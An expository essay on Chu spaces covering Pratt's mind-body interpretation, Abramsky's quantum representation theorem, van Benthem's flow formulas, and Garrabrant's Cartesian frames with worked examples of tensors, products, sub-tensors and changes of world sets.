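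In Pratt's view, Descartes assumed without noticing that bodies affecting bodies and minds affecting minds are the easy cases. Pratt instead takes the interaction between mind and body as basic and derives the other two kinds from it.

Pratt represents bodies by sets and minds by "antisets", which are the objects of Setᵒᵖ. Sets and antisets have the same elements but different arrows. A function between sets can merge elements, and its target can contain new ones. An arrow from X to X′ in Setᵒᵖ is a function from X′ to X read backward, so it replaces each element of X by all the elements of X′ that the function sends there. This copies the element if there are several and deletes it if there are none. Pratt associates merging and adding with the physical, because mathematicians do this to spaces and algebras, and copying and deleting with the mental, because people do this to proofs, spreadsheets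 and other symbolic objects.

Pratt also argues from structure. He compares a set, which has no operations, to dust. An antiset corresponds to a complete atomic Boolean algebra, which has every operation that its homomorphisms could preserve, and he calls it "the ultimate know-it-all". Both arguments are analogies. Set and its opposite do differ mathematically, but factories also copy physical objects, and people also merge ideas.

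Pratt interprets a Chu space as joining a body A to a mind X. The points of A are events, and the states in X are states of mind. All the points exist together, whereas the states are alternatives, and only one holds at a time. When the alphabet is {0, 1}, r(a, x) = 1 means that event a has occurred by the time of state x. Pratt reads this entry both as causation, in which a leaves an impression on the later state x, and as inference, in which x implies that a occurred earlier. Logic therefore runs from states to events, against the direction of time. In Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", x is the thinker's state and a is the event of the thinker's existence. Pratt says that for this reason the conclusion should be "I was".

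### Deriving the interaction of points with points

Let R be the relation that holds between a and x when r(a, x) = 1. Pratt derives the other interactions from R by residuation, which is a kind of division for relations. If R relates U to V and T relates U to W, the right residual R\T is the largest relation S from V to W such that u T w holds whenever u R v and v S w. In terms of elements,

R\T = {(v, w) : for every u, if u R v then u T w}.

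Similarly, if T relates U to W and S relates V to W, the left residual is

T/S = {(u, v) : for every w, if v S w then u T w}.

Dividing R by itself on each side gives a relation between points and a relation between states:

- a precedes b when, for every state x, r(b, x) = 1 implies r(a, x) = 1;
- x can pass to y when, for every point a, r(a, x) = 1 implies r(a, y) = 1.

The precedence relation between events is R/R, and the transition relation between states is R\R. An event precedes another if no state records the later one without the earlier one. A transition is possible if it does not undo any event. Neither relation involves direct contact between two events or two states. Pratt says that a body can meet another body "only indirectly."

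Take a program that reads two files, in either order, and then merges them. It has three events and five possible states:

| Event | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read first file | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| read second file | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| merge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The merge has occurred only in x₄, where both reads have also occurred, so both reads precede it in the program's schedule. Neither read precedes the other, because only the first has occurred in x₁ and only the second in x₂. Between states, the formula allows transitions from x₀ to x₁ or x₂, from each of these to x₃, and from x₃ to x₄. It also allows transitions in which several events occur at once, such as x₀ to x₃. It does not allow a transition from x₁ to x₂, because that would undo the first read.

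The transpose has the five states as rows and the three events as columns. Pratt interprets it as an automaton, a machine that moves between states. The schedule and the automaton thus contain the same information, so a programmer can think about either the order of events or the possible states.

The formulas define a relation on the points and a relation on the states of any matrix over {0, 1}. Both relations are reflexive and transitive, and they are partial orders if the matrix has no repeated rows or columns. Topologists define an order on the points of a space in the same way, though usually in the opposite direction.

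We cannot in general recover the matrix from these orders alone. Suppose the two points of M, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, are the two branches of a program. Exactly one branch has occurred in each state, so the branches exclude each other and neither precedes the other. Two independent events, whose matrix has all four possible columns, also have no precedence between them. The order on the points is the same in both cases, so we need the matrix to determine whether the events can occur together. This is a good mathematical reason to start with the relation between points and states.

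Precedence in this sense is weaker than causation, because two events that happen to occur in exactly the same listed states would each precede the other.

### Quantum systems

Pratt also compared the two residuals with the inner and outer products of quantum mechanics, but he did not prove a theorem about the correspondence. Samson Abramsky later proved one in *Big Toy Models*, using probabilities as letters.

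Abramsky describes a physical system by the conditions it can be in and the yes-or-no questions one can ask about it. The conditions are the points of a Chu space, the questions are its states, and the matrix entry is the probability of the answer "yes". In quantum mechanics, a nonzero vector ψ in a complex Hilbert space H represents the condition of a system, and a closed subspace S represents a question. If P is the orthogonal projection onto S, the entry is

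r(ψ, S) = ‖Pψ‖² / ‖ψ‖².

For example, if ψ is (1, 1, 1) and S consists of the multiples of (1, 0, 0), the probability is 1/3. Two vectors have the same row exactly when one is a multiple of the other, because the question given by the line through ψ has probability 1 only for multiples of ψ. The points of the biextensional collapse are therefore the lines of H, which physicists already use to represent the pure states of a system.

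Let (g, h) be a morphism between the collapsed spaces of H and another Hilbert space H′, both of dimension greater than 2, with g injective. Abramsky proves that g comes from a unitary or antiunitary map. A unitary map is a linear bijection that preserves inner products. An antiunitary map is a bijection that preserves sums but replaces scalars and inner products by their complex conjugates. These maps are the symmetries of quantum mechanics. For example, change over time is unitary and time reversal is antiunitary.

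The proof uses only two values of the probability. An entry is 1 exactly when the vector lies in the subspace, so a line ℓ lies in h(S) exactly when g(ℓ) lies in S. Since g is injective, it follows that h(g(ℓ)) = ℓ. An entry is 0 exactly when the vector is orthogonal to the subspace, so g preserves orthogonality:

r(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) = r(ℓ₁, h(g(ℓ₂))) = r′(g(ℓ₁), g(ℓ₂)),

where r′ is the matrix of H′. A theorem of Eugene Wigner then gives a linear or antilinear map f from H to H′ that induces g and preserves inner products up to conjugation.

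It remains to show that f is surjective, which most versions of Wigner's theorem assume. Suppose that a vector ψ of H′ is outside the range of f. Then g sends no line to the line through ψ, so h sends the line through ψ to the zero subspace. The corresponding column contains only 0s, so ψ is orthogonal to the whole range. For any nonzero χ in the range, ψ + χ is also outside the range, so it is orthogonal to χ too. But the inner product of ψ + χ with χ equals that of χ with itself, which is not 0.

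Since the argument depends only on whether an entry is 0, 1 or something in between, the three letters "no", "yes" and "maybe" are enough. The two obvious ways to use only two letters both fail. If we record only whether the answer is certainly "yes", each entry records only whether a vector lies in a subspace. The map of ℂ³ that doubles the first coordinate sends subspaces to subspaces, so it gives a morphism, but it sends the orthogonal vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) to (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), whose inner product is 3. A similar construction gives a counterexample if we record only whether the answer is certainly "no". Abramsky left open whether some other reduction to two letters would work, and whether g has to be injective.

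Abramsky considers the objection that he put the quantum structure in by hand. He replies that, once we have the matrix, only two sets and a function remain, and a morphism could be any pair of functions that satisfies the adjointness condition. Surprisingly, this condition forces f to be unitary or antiunitary. But the questions and probabilities still come from the Hilbert space, so the theorem is a representation of quantum mechanics, not a derivation of it.

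The representation also excludes some ordinary maps. For example, the inclusion of ℂ³ in ℂ⁴ preserves inner products but is not part of a morphism. On vectors of ℂ³, the question given by the line through (1, 0, 0, 1) has probability at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 at (1, 0, 0). No subspace of ℂ³ gives the same probabilities, because every nonzero subspace gives probability 1 to its own vectors.

### Which statements do morphisms preserve?

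In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (2000), the logician Johan van Benthem asks which statements remain true when we follow a morphism from one Chu space to another. He treats a Chu space over {0, 1} as a model for a logical language with separate variables for points and states. A flow formula is a statement built from r(a, x) = 1 and r(a, x) = 0 with "and", "or", "for some point" and "for every state".

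Let (g, h) be a morphism. If a flow formula is true of a point a and a state h(y) in the source, it is true of g(a) and y in the target. For basic statements, this is the adjointness condition. If some point of the source satisfies a condition, its image in the target satisfies it too. If every state of the source satisfies a condition, then h(y) satisfies it for every state y of the target, so every such y satisfies it too.

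Precedence is a flow formula, because it means that r(b, x) = 0 or r(a, x) = 1 for every state x. So if a precedes b, then g(a) precedes g(b). The formula for transitions quantifies over all points, so morphisms carry it backward. If y can pass to y′ in the target, then h(y) can pass to h(y′) in the source. In general, the statements that morphisms carry backward use "for every point" and "for some state". De Paiva and Pratt mistakenly give these quantifiers for flow formulas.

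Van Benthem also proves the converse: every first-order statement preserved by all morphisms is logically equivalent to a flow formula. For finite matrices, there is a morphism from one to another exactly when every flow formula without free variables that is true of the first is also true of the second. So if there is no morphism, some such formula is true of the first and false of the second. There is no morphism from M to the one-entry matrix (1) because M has points a and b such that every state has a 0 at one of them, and (1) does not. There is no morphism from (1) to M because (1) has a point with a 1 in every state, and M does not.

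Flow formulas can also show that a matrix has no symmetries. Gordon Plotkin and Pratt found that the identity is the only morphism from the following space to itself. Its points are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its columns correspond to the sets {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. Van Benthem explains this by describing each point:

- Point 1 is the only point that belongs to every column containing either of two points that never occur together, namely 3 and 4.
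- Point 2 is the only point that belongs to every column without 1.
- Point 3 is the only point missing from the column that contains both 1 and 2.
- Point 4 is the only point whose columns all contain both 1 and 2.

Flow formulas express all four descriptions, so a morphism must send each point to itself.

In topology, the result separates the properties that continuous functions preserve from those they do not. A space is Hausdorff if any two different points lie in disjoint open sets. This definition uses "for every" with points and "for some" with open sets, the reverse of flow formulas, and continuous functions do not preserve the property. For example, a two-point space is Hausdorff if every subset is open, but not if only the empty set and the whole space are open. The identity function from the first space to the second is continuous. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*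 (2024) extends van Benthem's approach and answers some of the questions he raised.

### Is the duality more than a formal symmetry?

None of these theorems depends on calling the states mental. Any table can be transposed, including one of students and exam questions, so having a transpose does not show that a table's states are mental. In 1997 the logician Stephen Simpson raised a broader doubt, challenging Pratt to explain the general intellectual interest of Chu spaces, "if they have any". Pratt (1997) answered in *Reply to Simpson* that they unify topological spaces and inner product spaces. This is a reason for mathematicians to study them, but it does not address the claim about mind and body.

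Pratt had already accepted part of the objection in the 1995 paper. He wrote that the interaction in a Chu space was "no more than a formal notion" until he connected it with causation through the two readings of r(a, x). He argued that no other theory had satisfactorily explained how real mental and physical planes interact. He granted it was "a good question" whether a theory with only one kind of substance would handle Descartes's problem equally well. But he thought such theories could not compete in concurrent computation, quantum mechanics, logic and the foundations of mathematics, where he also used Chu spaces.

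Pratt reduces three kinds of interaction to one, but it is the one that Descartes's critics found mysterious. They asked how a physical event could affect a mind, and a 1 in the matrix records only that it did. The account's success in other areas does not explain how, because the file-merging example works just as well when the states belong to a computer. Pratt also extends his account to newts, pet rocks and electrons. If all of these have minds, "mind" means little more than a set of possible states, which is far from what Descartes meant by a thinking substance.

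The applications to physics show that the matrix of a Chu space does little to determine how we should interpret its points and states. Pratt treats the vectors that describe a quantum system as states and the corresponding propositions as points, while Abramsky treats the vectors as points and the questions as states. Since the morphisms in Abramsky's theorem are invertible, we could transpose all his matrices and keep the same symmetries. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to put the vectors on the physical side rather than the mental side.

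## What do Cartesian frames take from the theory of Chu spaces?

According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, "Mathematically, Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces", and the new name only signals an interpretation about agency, which leads to different mathematical questions. Garrabrant reads the points of a Chu space as an agent's options and the states as its environment's options, whereas Pratt read points as bodies and states as minds. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes most of its content as standard facts about Chu spaces and takes its symbols from linear logic.

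The definitions of morphisms, duals and the five operations therefore carry over unchanged, but the alphabet differs in practice. Much of the work on Chu spaces uses only the letters 0 and 1, while a frame has a letter for every possible world. With more letters, two entries are less likely to be equal, so fewer pairs of functions satisfy the adjointness condition.

| Chu space | Reading as a Cartesian frame |
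|---|---|
| alphabet | the set W of possible worlds |
| points | the ways the agent can choose to be |
| states | the ways the environment can be |
| entry r(a, x) | the world that results from a and x |
| morphism 𝒜 → ℬ | a way for the agent of 𝒜 to play in the environment of ℬ |
| dual 𝒜* | the environment of 𝒜 as agent, and the agent as environment |
| sum 𝒜 ⊕ ℬ | an agent that chooses which of two games to play |
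| product 𝒜 & ℬ | an agent that must be ready for either game |
| tensor 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ | two agents acting as a team |
| par 𝒜 ⅋ ℬ | the tensor with agents and environments exchanged |
| internal hom 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ | the agent of ℬ with the agent of 𝒜 missing |
| 0, unit of the sum | an agent with no options |
| ⊤, unit of the product | an agent with one option and no possible environment |
| ℐ, unit of the tensor | a bystander with one option, who may be in any world |
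| ⊥, unit of par | an agent that can choose any world |

Garrabrant avoids calling the points "actions" or "outputs". A point can be a single act or a policy that covers many situations.

### Interfaces and strength

A morphism (g, h) from 𝒜 = (A, r, X) to ℬ = (B, s, Y) lets us build a third frame, with the agent of 𝒜 and the environment of ℬ. Its entry at a and y is

t(a, y) = r(a, h(y)) = s(g(a), y).

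In the first formula, h turns y into a state of 𝒜, so the agent of 𝒜 still faces one of its usual environments. In the second, g turns a into a point of ℬ, so the environment of ℬ still meets one of its usual agents. Garrabrant therefore calls a morphism an interface. The morphism is also the composite of two simpler ones. The first, from 𝒜 to (A, t, Y), changes only the environment, and the second, from (A, t, Y) to ℬ, changes only the agent.

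If there is a morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ, the agent of ℬ is also at least as strong as the agent of 𝒜. An agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row of its matrix lies entirely in S. By the adjointness condition, every entry in row g(a) of ℬ also occurs in row a of 𝒜. So if row a lies in S, row g(a) does too, and the agent of ℬ can ensure everything that the agent of 𝒜 can.

Garrabrant's example is a student on the day before a test. If she ignores the test, her grade is C+. If she studies, the grade depends on whether she oversleeps and on whether her teacher is typical or demanding:

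| Student today | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | bad | good | fair |
| ignore the test | C+ | C+ | C+ |

Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers for a guaranteed A+, which would add a row of A+ entries to the matrix. If instead she knew today that the teacher was demanding, the matrix would lose its middle column. There is a morphism from today's frame to each of these frames, because an agent becomes stronger when it gains an option or can rule out an environment.

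If all the grades are different, neither of the two stronger frames has a morphism to the other. The row for copying contains only A+, which does not occur in the informed student's frame. In the other direction, yesterday's column for a typical teacher would have to pull back to a column in which studying leads to a bad or fair grade, but that column contains only good, C+ and A+.

Strength in this sense depends on more than the sets an agent can ensure. For example, the matrix M, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the single row (1 0) are both frames over {0, 1}. In each, the agent can ensure only the set of both worlds, but there is no morphism from M to (1 0).

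Two frames can also have morphisms in both directions without being equivalent. Suppose the outcome is w₁ if the agent and the environment both offer a handshake and w₀ otherwise. The 2 × 2 matrix of these outcomes has a morphism to the one-entry matrix (w₀), which represents the situation after the environment promises not to shake hands. It also has a morphism from (w₀), which represents the situation after the agent makes the same promise. Garrabrant concludes that "stronger" combines two ideas, having more options and facing fewer environments, which usually but not always go together.

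### Choosing a game and being ready for either

Garrabrant illustrates the sum with a woman named Rebecca. In one frame, she is a chess player considering which opening to use. In the other, she wants to eat and is considering putting her plate on the board and having lunch. In the sum of these two frames, her options are the chess openings together with the lunch options. Each state of the environment is a pair, with one state from each frame, because it must include a response to her choice, whichever frame that choice comes from.

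In a product, the environment determines the game. The agent therefore needs a pair of plans, one for each game, and only one of them takes effect. Let Rain be the frame of an agent who decides whether to carry an umbrella when it is certain to rain, and let Sun be the same frame for certain sunshine. Each has two rows and one column. If U and N stand for umbrella and no umbrella, and R and S for rain and sun, the product is:

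| Rain & Sun | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| always carry it | UR | US |
| never carry it | NR | NS |
| carry it only in rain | UR | NS |
| carry it only in sun | NR | US |

This is the frame of someone who sees the weather before deciding. We can take "always" and "never" as the basic options and build "match the rain" and "match the sun" from them as policies, or start with the second pair and build the first. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats neither pair as more basic, and there is no reason in the matrix to prefer one.

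The sum of Rain and Sun has four rows and one column, with the entries UR, NR, US and NS. This is ⊥ for these four worlds. Its agent picks both the weather and the umbrella, so the environment determines nothing.

There are morphisms from Rain & Sun to Rain and from Rain to Rain ⊕ Sun. An agent who must be ready for either kind of weather is therefore weaker than one who can count on rain. It has four options instead of two, but it also faces more environments. An agent who can choose the weather is stronger than both. In general, the defining properties of coproducts and products make the sum the weakest agent at least as strong as both 𝒜 and ℬ, and the product the strongest agent at most as strong as either.

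### Teams

Garrabrant illustrates the tensor product with a mining robot and a drilling robot whose decisions a supervisor can override. In 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ, the supervisor controls both robots at once, so its options are the pairs (a, b).

To explain the states, let Alice be the agent of 𝒜 and Bob the agent of ℬ. Each is part of the other's environment. If we fix everything outside the team, each choice by Bob completes an environment for Alice, which gives a function from B to X. Each choice by Alice likewise completes an environment for Bob, which gives a function from A to Y. The two functions must give the same world for every pair of choices, and this is the equation that defines a state of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ.

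The vote of Jack, Kate and Luke, whose eight worlds record who votes for the party, shows how strict this equation is. For the team of Jack and Kate, only two of the 256 candidate pairs of functions satisfy it, one for each way Luke can vote:

| Jack and Kate | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| both for | JK | JKL |
| only Jack for | J | JL |
| only Kate for | K | KL |
| neither for | ∅ | L |

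This matrix is the transpose of Luke's frame, in which Luke is the agent and Jack and Kate are the environment. The equation between worlds implies that Luke is the only other voter, so nobody had to specify it.

If Luke joins the team, the team's frame becomes the tensor of Luke's frame with its dual. The tensor's states are the morphisms from Luke's frame to itself. All eight entries of Luke's frame are different, so the only such morphism is the identity. The team of three therefore has one state and eight options, and each world occurs once. Its frame is ⊥, which means the three voters together can choose any world.

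An agent and its environment do not always form such a powerful team. The states of M ⊗ M* are the two morphisms from M to itself, the identity and the swap. Each option of the team leads to world 1 in one state and world 0 in the other, so the team cannot ensure either world. With only two worlds, the matrices fit together in a second way. The tensor product includes every way they fit together, whether or not it makes sense in the situation we had in mind.

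The internal hom 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ represents the team ℬ without its member 𝒜. Its points are the morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ, which are the ways for the agent of 𝒜 to fill the role of the agent of ℬ. Its states are pairs (a, y), because the environment must provide both the missing member's choice a and the team's surroundings y. Garrabrant describes 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ as "ℬ with an 𝒜-shaped hole in it" and compares it to a football team without one of its players.

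Let 𝒜 be Jack's frame and ℬ the frame of the team of Jack and Kate. A morphism from 𝒜 to ℬ must send each of Jack's votes to a team option in which Jack votes the same way. Kate's vote must be the same for both of Jack's votes, because the backward function assigns a single vote by Kate to each of Luke's votes. This leaves two morphisms, one for each of Kate's votes. The states are the four combinations of Jack's and Luke's votes, so 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ is Kate's frame.

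Two identities can also be read in terms of agents. The frame ℐ ⊸ 𝒜 is 𝒜, since removing a bystander changes nothing, and 𝒜 ⊸ ⊥ is 𝒜*, since removing an agent from an all-powerful team leaves the agent's environment.

### Agents who cannot form a team

An agent can prevent S if some row of its matrix contains no world in S. Suppose the agent of 𝒜 can ensure S with option a, and the agent of ℬ can prevent S with option b. If the team chose (a, b), the resulting world would have to be both inside and outside S. So 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ has no states and collapses to ⊤, an agent with an option but no possible world. This is the earlier rule about rows that share no letter, because we can take S to be the set of worlds in row a.

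For example, Rain ⊗ Sun has four points and no states, because one agent is certain of rain and the other of sunshine. The tensor of Jack's frame with itself also has no states, because one copy of Jack could vote for the party while the other votes against it. More generally, 𝒜 ⊗ 𝒜 has no states whenever the agent of 𝒜 can both ensure and prevent the same set. Garrabrant therefore advises using the tensor only for agents that do not overlap.

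However, the tensor does not detect every overlap. For example, the formula for M ⊗ M treats the two copies of M as separate agents. M ⊗ M has two states because each row of M contains both worlds, so the agent cannot ensure or prevent either one.

Conversely, a tensor product can lack states even when no such conflict exists. Let M₃ be the 3 × 3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Every row of M and of M₃ contains both worlds, so neither agent can prevent anything that the other can ensure. A state of M ⊗ M₃ would be a 2 × 3 grid. Each of its three columns would have to be a column of M, with exactly one 1, so the grid would contain three 1s. But each of its two rows would have to be a column of M₃, also with exactly one 1, so the grid would contain only two. In every environment of M, exactly one of the agent's two options leads to world 1, and in every environment of M₃, exactly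 one of three does. No joint environment can satisfy both conditions.

Par is nearly always trivial because of the earlier rule about columns that share no letter. For example, Jack's frame has columns in which Luke votes against the party, and Kate's has columns in which he votes for it. These columns share no world, so the par of the two frames has no points. Garrabrant explains that par is trivial whenever something about the world depends on neither agent. This is true of most examples because they involve small agents in a large environment. Garrabrant includes par for completeness and does not expect to use it much.

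The vote does provide some cases in which par is not trivial. Each group of voters has a frame, from ℐ for the empty group to ⊥ for all three, and the dual of a group's frame is the frame of everyone else. The operations then behave as follows:

- The tensor of two groups with no common member is their union. If they have a common member, the tensor has no states.
- The par of two groups that together include everyone is their overlap. If someone is in neither group, the par has no points.
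- The internal hom from one group to a larger one consists of the additional members. If the first group is not contained in the second, the internal hom has no points.

The par of the group of Kate and Luke with the group of Jack and Luke is therefore Luke's frame. The internal hom 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ = 𝒜* ⅋ ℬ is also a par, but it is less often trivial. When 𝒜 is a small agent, 𝒜* controls almost everything, so 𝒜* and ℬ are much more likely to together control the whole world.

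### Choices and uncertainty

Transposing Jack's frame gives the frame of Kate and Luke as a team, with Jack as their environment. Both sides are voters, so exchanging them causes no difficulty. But transposing the frame Rain & Sun gives an agent who chooses between rain and sunshine without knowing the other side's policy on umbrellas. Nobody chose the weather in the original story, and rain was possible only because the agent could not rule it out.

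Garrabrant raises this problem in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, warning that we "may mean something different by 'possible'" for agents and for environments. An agent's options are possible because it is free to choose them. The environment's options could be possible in the same sense, or they could represent what the agent does not know. In the second reading, each state is a hypothesis about how the world depends on the agent's choice, and transposition exchanges choices with uncertainty. It swaps the "could" in "I could do X" with the "could" in "the world could have property Y", and turns the question "What will I do?" into "What game am I playing?"

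A column of a frame is a row of the dual frame, where it can have a very different meaning. Suppose the party takes place if at least two people vote for it. In the column of Jack's frame where Kate and Luke both vote for the party, it takes place whatever Jack does. For Jack, this column represents the possibility that his vote makes no difference, while in the dual frame it represents Kate and Luke's power to ensure that the party takes place.

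Garrabrant adds that with probabilities, duality exchanges mixed strategies with probabilistic uncertainty. Suppose the agent chooses a with probability p(a) and the environment is independently in state x with probability q(x). The probability of a world w is the sum of

p(a) q(x)

over all pairs with r(a, x) = w. Transposing the matrix and exchanging p and q leaves this sum unchanged. But an agent can choose p to suit its goals, while it should choose q to fit the evidence. An agent that treated the two alike would believe in sunshine because it wanted sunshine. The formula is symmetric, but the advice we would give an agent about p and q is not.

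This affects how we interpret any formula with a star in it. The identity 𝒜 ⊸ ⊥ ≅ 𝒜* describes what remains when we remove an agent from an all-powerful team. For Jack, what remains is a team of two other voters. For the person with the umbrella, it is an agent that controls the weather, and we have to decide whether that agent is real or just a convenient fiction.

### An earlier reading as games

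Reading the two sides of the matrix as opposing players is an older idea than Cartesian frames. In *Games semantics for linear logic*, Lafont and Streicher (1991) defined a game as a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and an evaluation that combines one of each. They also called the strategies "vectors" and the co-strategies "forms", because they wanted one definition to cover games, vector spaces and topological spaces. De Paiva and Pratt call this the first paper to relate linear logic and games, a connection that Andreas Blass, Abramsky and others later applied to the meaning of computer programs.

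Lafont and Streicher used games to interpret proofs. They did not need the entries to be possible worlds, and they were not asking what an agent can bring about. Vannucci (2024), in *Categories of Games and Chu Spaces*, finds it curious that work on linear logic described Chu spaces in the language of two-player games, and uses Chu spaces to represent games themselves. Each row lists one strategy for each player, and each column is an outcome. The entry is 1 if the strategies lead to that outcome and 0 otherwise. The vote would become an 8 × 8 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. Only the row labels would show who controls which vote. This matrix describes the game from outside, whereas Jack's 2 × 4 frame describes it from his position.

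A Cartesian frame resembles the normal form of a game, a table of payoffs for each combination of strategies. If the agent has a utility function u on the set of worlds W and the environment has a utility function v, replacing each world w in the frame with the pair (u(w), v(w)) gives such a table, although Garrabrant finds it a bit odd to give the environment a utility function. Frames leave out preferences because they describe what an agent could do, not what it will or should do.

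Game theorists also use the extensive form, a tree that records the order of the moves and what each player knows when moving. The normal form lists only complete strategies and their results. Garrabrant describes much of the work on frames as an attempt to recover the extensive form from the normal form. The umbrella example shows how this might be possible. The matrix of Rain & Sun does not represent time, but it has a row for every way of combining an entry from the rain column with an entry from the sun column. We would expect this pattern if the agent sees the weather before deciding.

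## What do Cartesian frames leave out, and what do they add?

The Chu construction applies to any closed category with pullbacks, but Cartesian frames use only sets. They also leave out the general proof of star-autonomy, Pavlović's universal property, Pratt's embeddings, and the link between morphisms and proofs. Garrabrant's stated reason in 2020 was limited time and limited familiarity with category theory, not doubt that the connections were important. In their 2021 exposition, Garrabrant and colleagues mention star-autonomy only in a footnote.

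Cartesian frames lose little by leaving out Pratt's embeddings, which use columns to record the structure of a group or a space. This use of columns has no obvious meaning for an agent. For example, the matrix that represents a set contains every possible column. As a frame, it describes an agent whose environment can assign any world to any option, so the agent controls nothing.

Garrabrant also doesn't need the general proof of star-autonomy, because he proves the laws of the tensor product directly for matrices. His proof of associativity, like the general proof, uses functions whose evaluations all agree.

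The link with proofs would be more useful. Some morphisms exist for all frames because they come from proofs in linear logic. One example is

𝒜 ⊗ (𝒜 ⊸ ℬ) → ℬ,

which corresponds to inferring B from A and "A implies B". In terms of agents, it puts a missing player back into the team. Another goes from (𝒜 ⊸ ℬ) ⊗ (ℬ ⊸ 𝒞) to 𝒜 ⊸ 𝒞 and fills the hole in one team with another team that has a hole of its own. Linear logic finds such interfaces without looking at any matrix.

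Garrabrant and colleagues plan to add probability to the theory, and other base categories might help. A set is convex if we can mix its elements with any given probabilities. Convex sets and the functions that preserve mixtures form a closed category with pullbacks, so we can apply the Chu construction with the set of probability distributions over W as the dualizing object. The general theorem then gives the dual, the tensor and the internal hom.

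For example, take M, the 2 × 2 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. If the agent chooses its first option with probability p and the environment is in its first state with probability q, the probability of world 1 is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p = 1/2, this probability is 1/2 for every q. The agent of M cannot ensure either world, but with a mixed strategy it can guarantee that each has probability 1/2.

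The 2021 exposition also describes a plan to rewrite the theory in more categorical terms. Garrabrant had suggested earlier that someone more proficient in category theory could greatly improve the framework by rebuilding it from the ground up. Neither seems to have led to a published theory so far.

### Changing the set of worlds

Most work on Chu spaces fixes the alphabet at the start. Garrabrant often changes it, because we can describe the same situation in more or less detail. Let p be a function from W to another set of worlds V. It gives a functor p° from frames over W to frames over V, which replaces each entry w by p(w):

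p°(A, r, X) = (A, p ∘ r, X).

A morphism keeps its two functions, which still satisfy the adjointness condition because applying p to both sides of r(a, h(y)) = s(g(a), y) leaves them equal. If p is surjective, V is a coarser description of the same situation.

Suppose an agent chooses which colour to think about, green or red, and whether to go for a walk or stay at home. The environment is safe or has bears in it. If each world specifies all of this, the frame has four rows, two columns and eight different entries. If the worlds leave out the agent's thoughts, rows that differ only in colour become equal, and the frame collapses to a 2 × 2 matrix. So whether two options count as the same act depends on how finely we describe the world.

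The functor p° commutes with transposition, preserves sums and products, and sends equivalent frames to equivalent frames. If an agent can ensure a set S of worlds, then in the new frame it can ensure the set of all p(w) with w in S.

The tensor product behaves differently. If (φ, ψ) is a state of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ, applying p to both sides of r(a, ψ(b)) = s(b, φ(a)) shows that it is also a state of p°(𝒜) ⊗ p°(ℬ). There is therefore a morphism

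p°(𝒜) ⊗ p°(ℬ) → p°(𝒜 ⊗ ℬ),

which is the identity on points and an inclusion on states. The team we get by forming the tensor first is at least as strong as the other, because it has the same options and faces a subset of the environments.

There may be no morphism in the other direction. In the vote of Jack, Kate and Luke, with only the coarse worlds Y and N, the true team of Jack and Kate has two columns. The tensor of their coarsened frames has six after collapse, one of which contains only Ys. The true team has no such column, so there is no morphism from it to the tensor.

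We expect this from the general theory, because the Chu construction acts on functors as well as on categories. *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* uses this fact. The identity functor on Set, together with the function p between the chosen objects W and V, gives p°. The resulting functors need to preserve the tensor only up to an arrow in one direction, the same direction as the morphism above. By duality, the arrow for par goes the other way, from p°(𝒜 ⅋ ℬ) to p°(𝒜) ⅋ p°(ℬ).

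The four extra columns are not always a mistake. Garrabrant describes a second voting system, in which a coin toss follows the vote. On heads the majority decides, and on tails one of the three voters becomes dictator. After collapse, the frames of Jack and Kate over {Y, N} are the same as before, because Jack's vote still either decides the matter or makes no difference. But the team of Jack and Kate now really does face six environments:

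| Situation | When the party takes place |
|---|---|
| majority rules, Luke against | both Jack and Kate vote for it |
| majority rules, Luke for | at least one of them votes for it |
| Jack is dictator | Jack votes for it |
| Kate is dictator | Kate votes for it |
| Luke is dictator, against | never |
| Luke is dictator, for | always |

Two different situations thus give Jack and Kate the same pair of coarse frames but different teams. No operation on the two frames alone could return the right team in both cases, so redefining the tensor would not help. Merging the worlds loses the information about how the agents combine.

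### Sub-tensors

Garrabrant's remedy is to let the modeller delete columns. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* defines a sub-tensor of 𝒜 and ℬ as a frame with all the points of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ but only a chosen set T of its states. Two conditions prevent us from deleting too much. If we move the agent of ℬ into the environment, the resulting frame, with points A and states B × T, must be biextensionally equivalent to 𝒜. If we instead move the agent of 𝒜 into the environment, the resulting frame, with points B and states A × T, must be biextensionally equivalent to ℬ.

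The true team under majority voting meets both conditions. Jack's coarse frame has three columns: the party always happens, happens only if he votes for it, or never happens. When Luke votes against the party, Kate's votes produce the second and third columns. When Luke votes for it, they produce the first and second. So all three columns occur, and by symmetry the same is true for Kate.

The six columns have 64 subsets, 40 of which are sub-tensors. Four of these contain only two columns, and one of those four is the true team. Another consists of the columns in which Jack or Kate is dictator. The definition therefore narrows the possibilities, but we still have to know the voting system to pick the right sub-tensor.

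Sub-tensors also explain a strange result about an agent and its environment. The tensor of M with its dual has two states, the identity and the swap, and the resulting team can't ensure either world. If we keep only the identity, we get a single column with entries 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the team can choose either world, as one would expect when the agent and its environment cooperate. For any frame 𝒜, the identity alone gives a sub-tensor of 𝒜 and 𝒜* with the entry r(a, x) at the point (a, x), so the agent and the environment together can bring about any world in the matrix.

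Some pairs of frames have no sub-tensor. For example, the tensor of M with the 3 × 3 matrix of the same kind has no states, so no subset of its states can restore the original frames.

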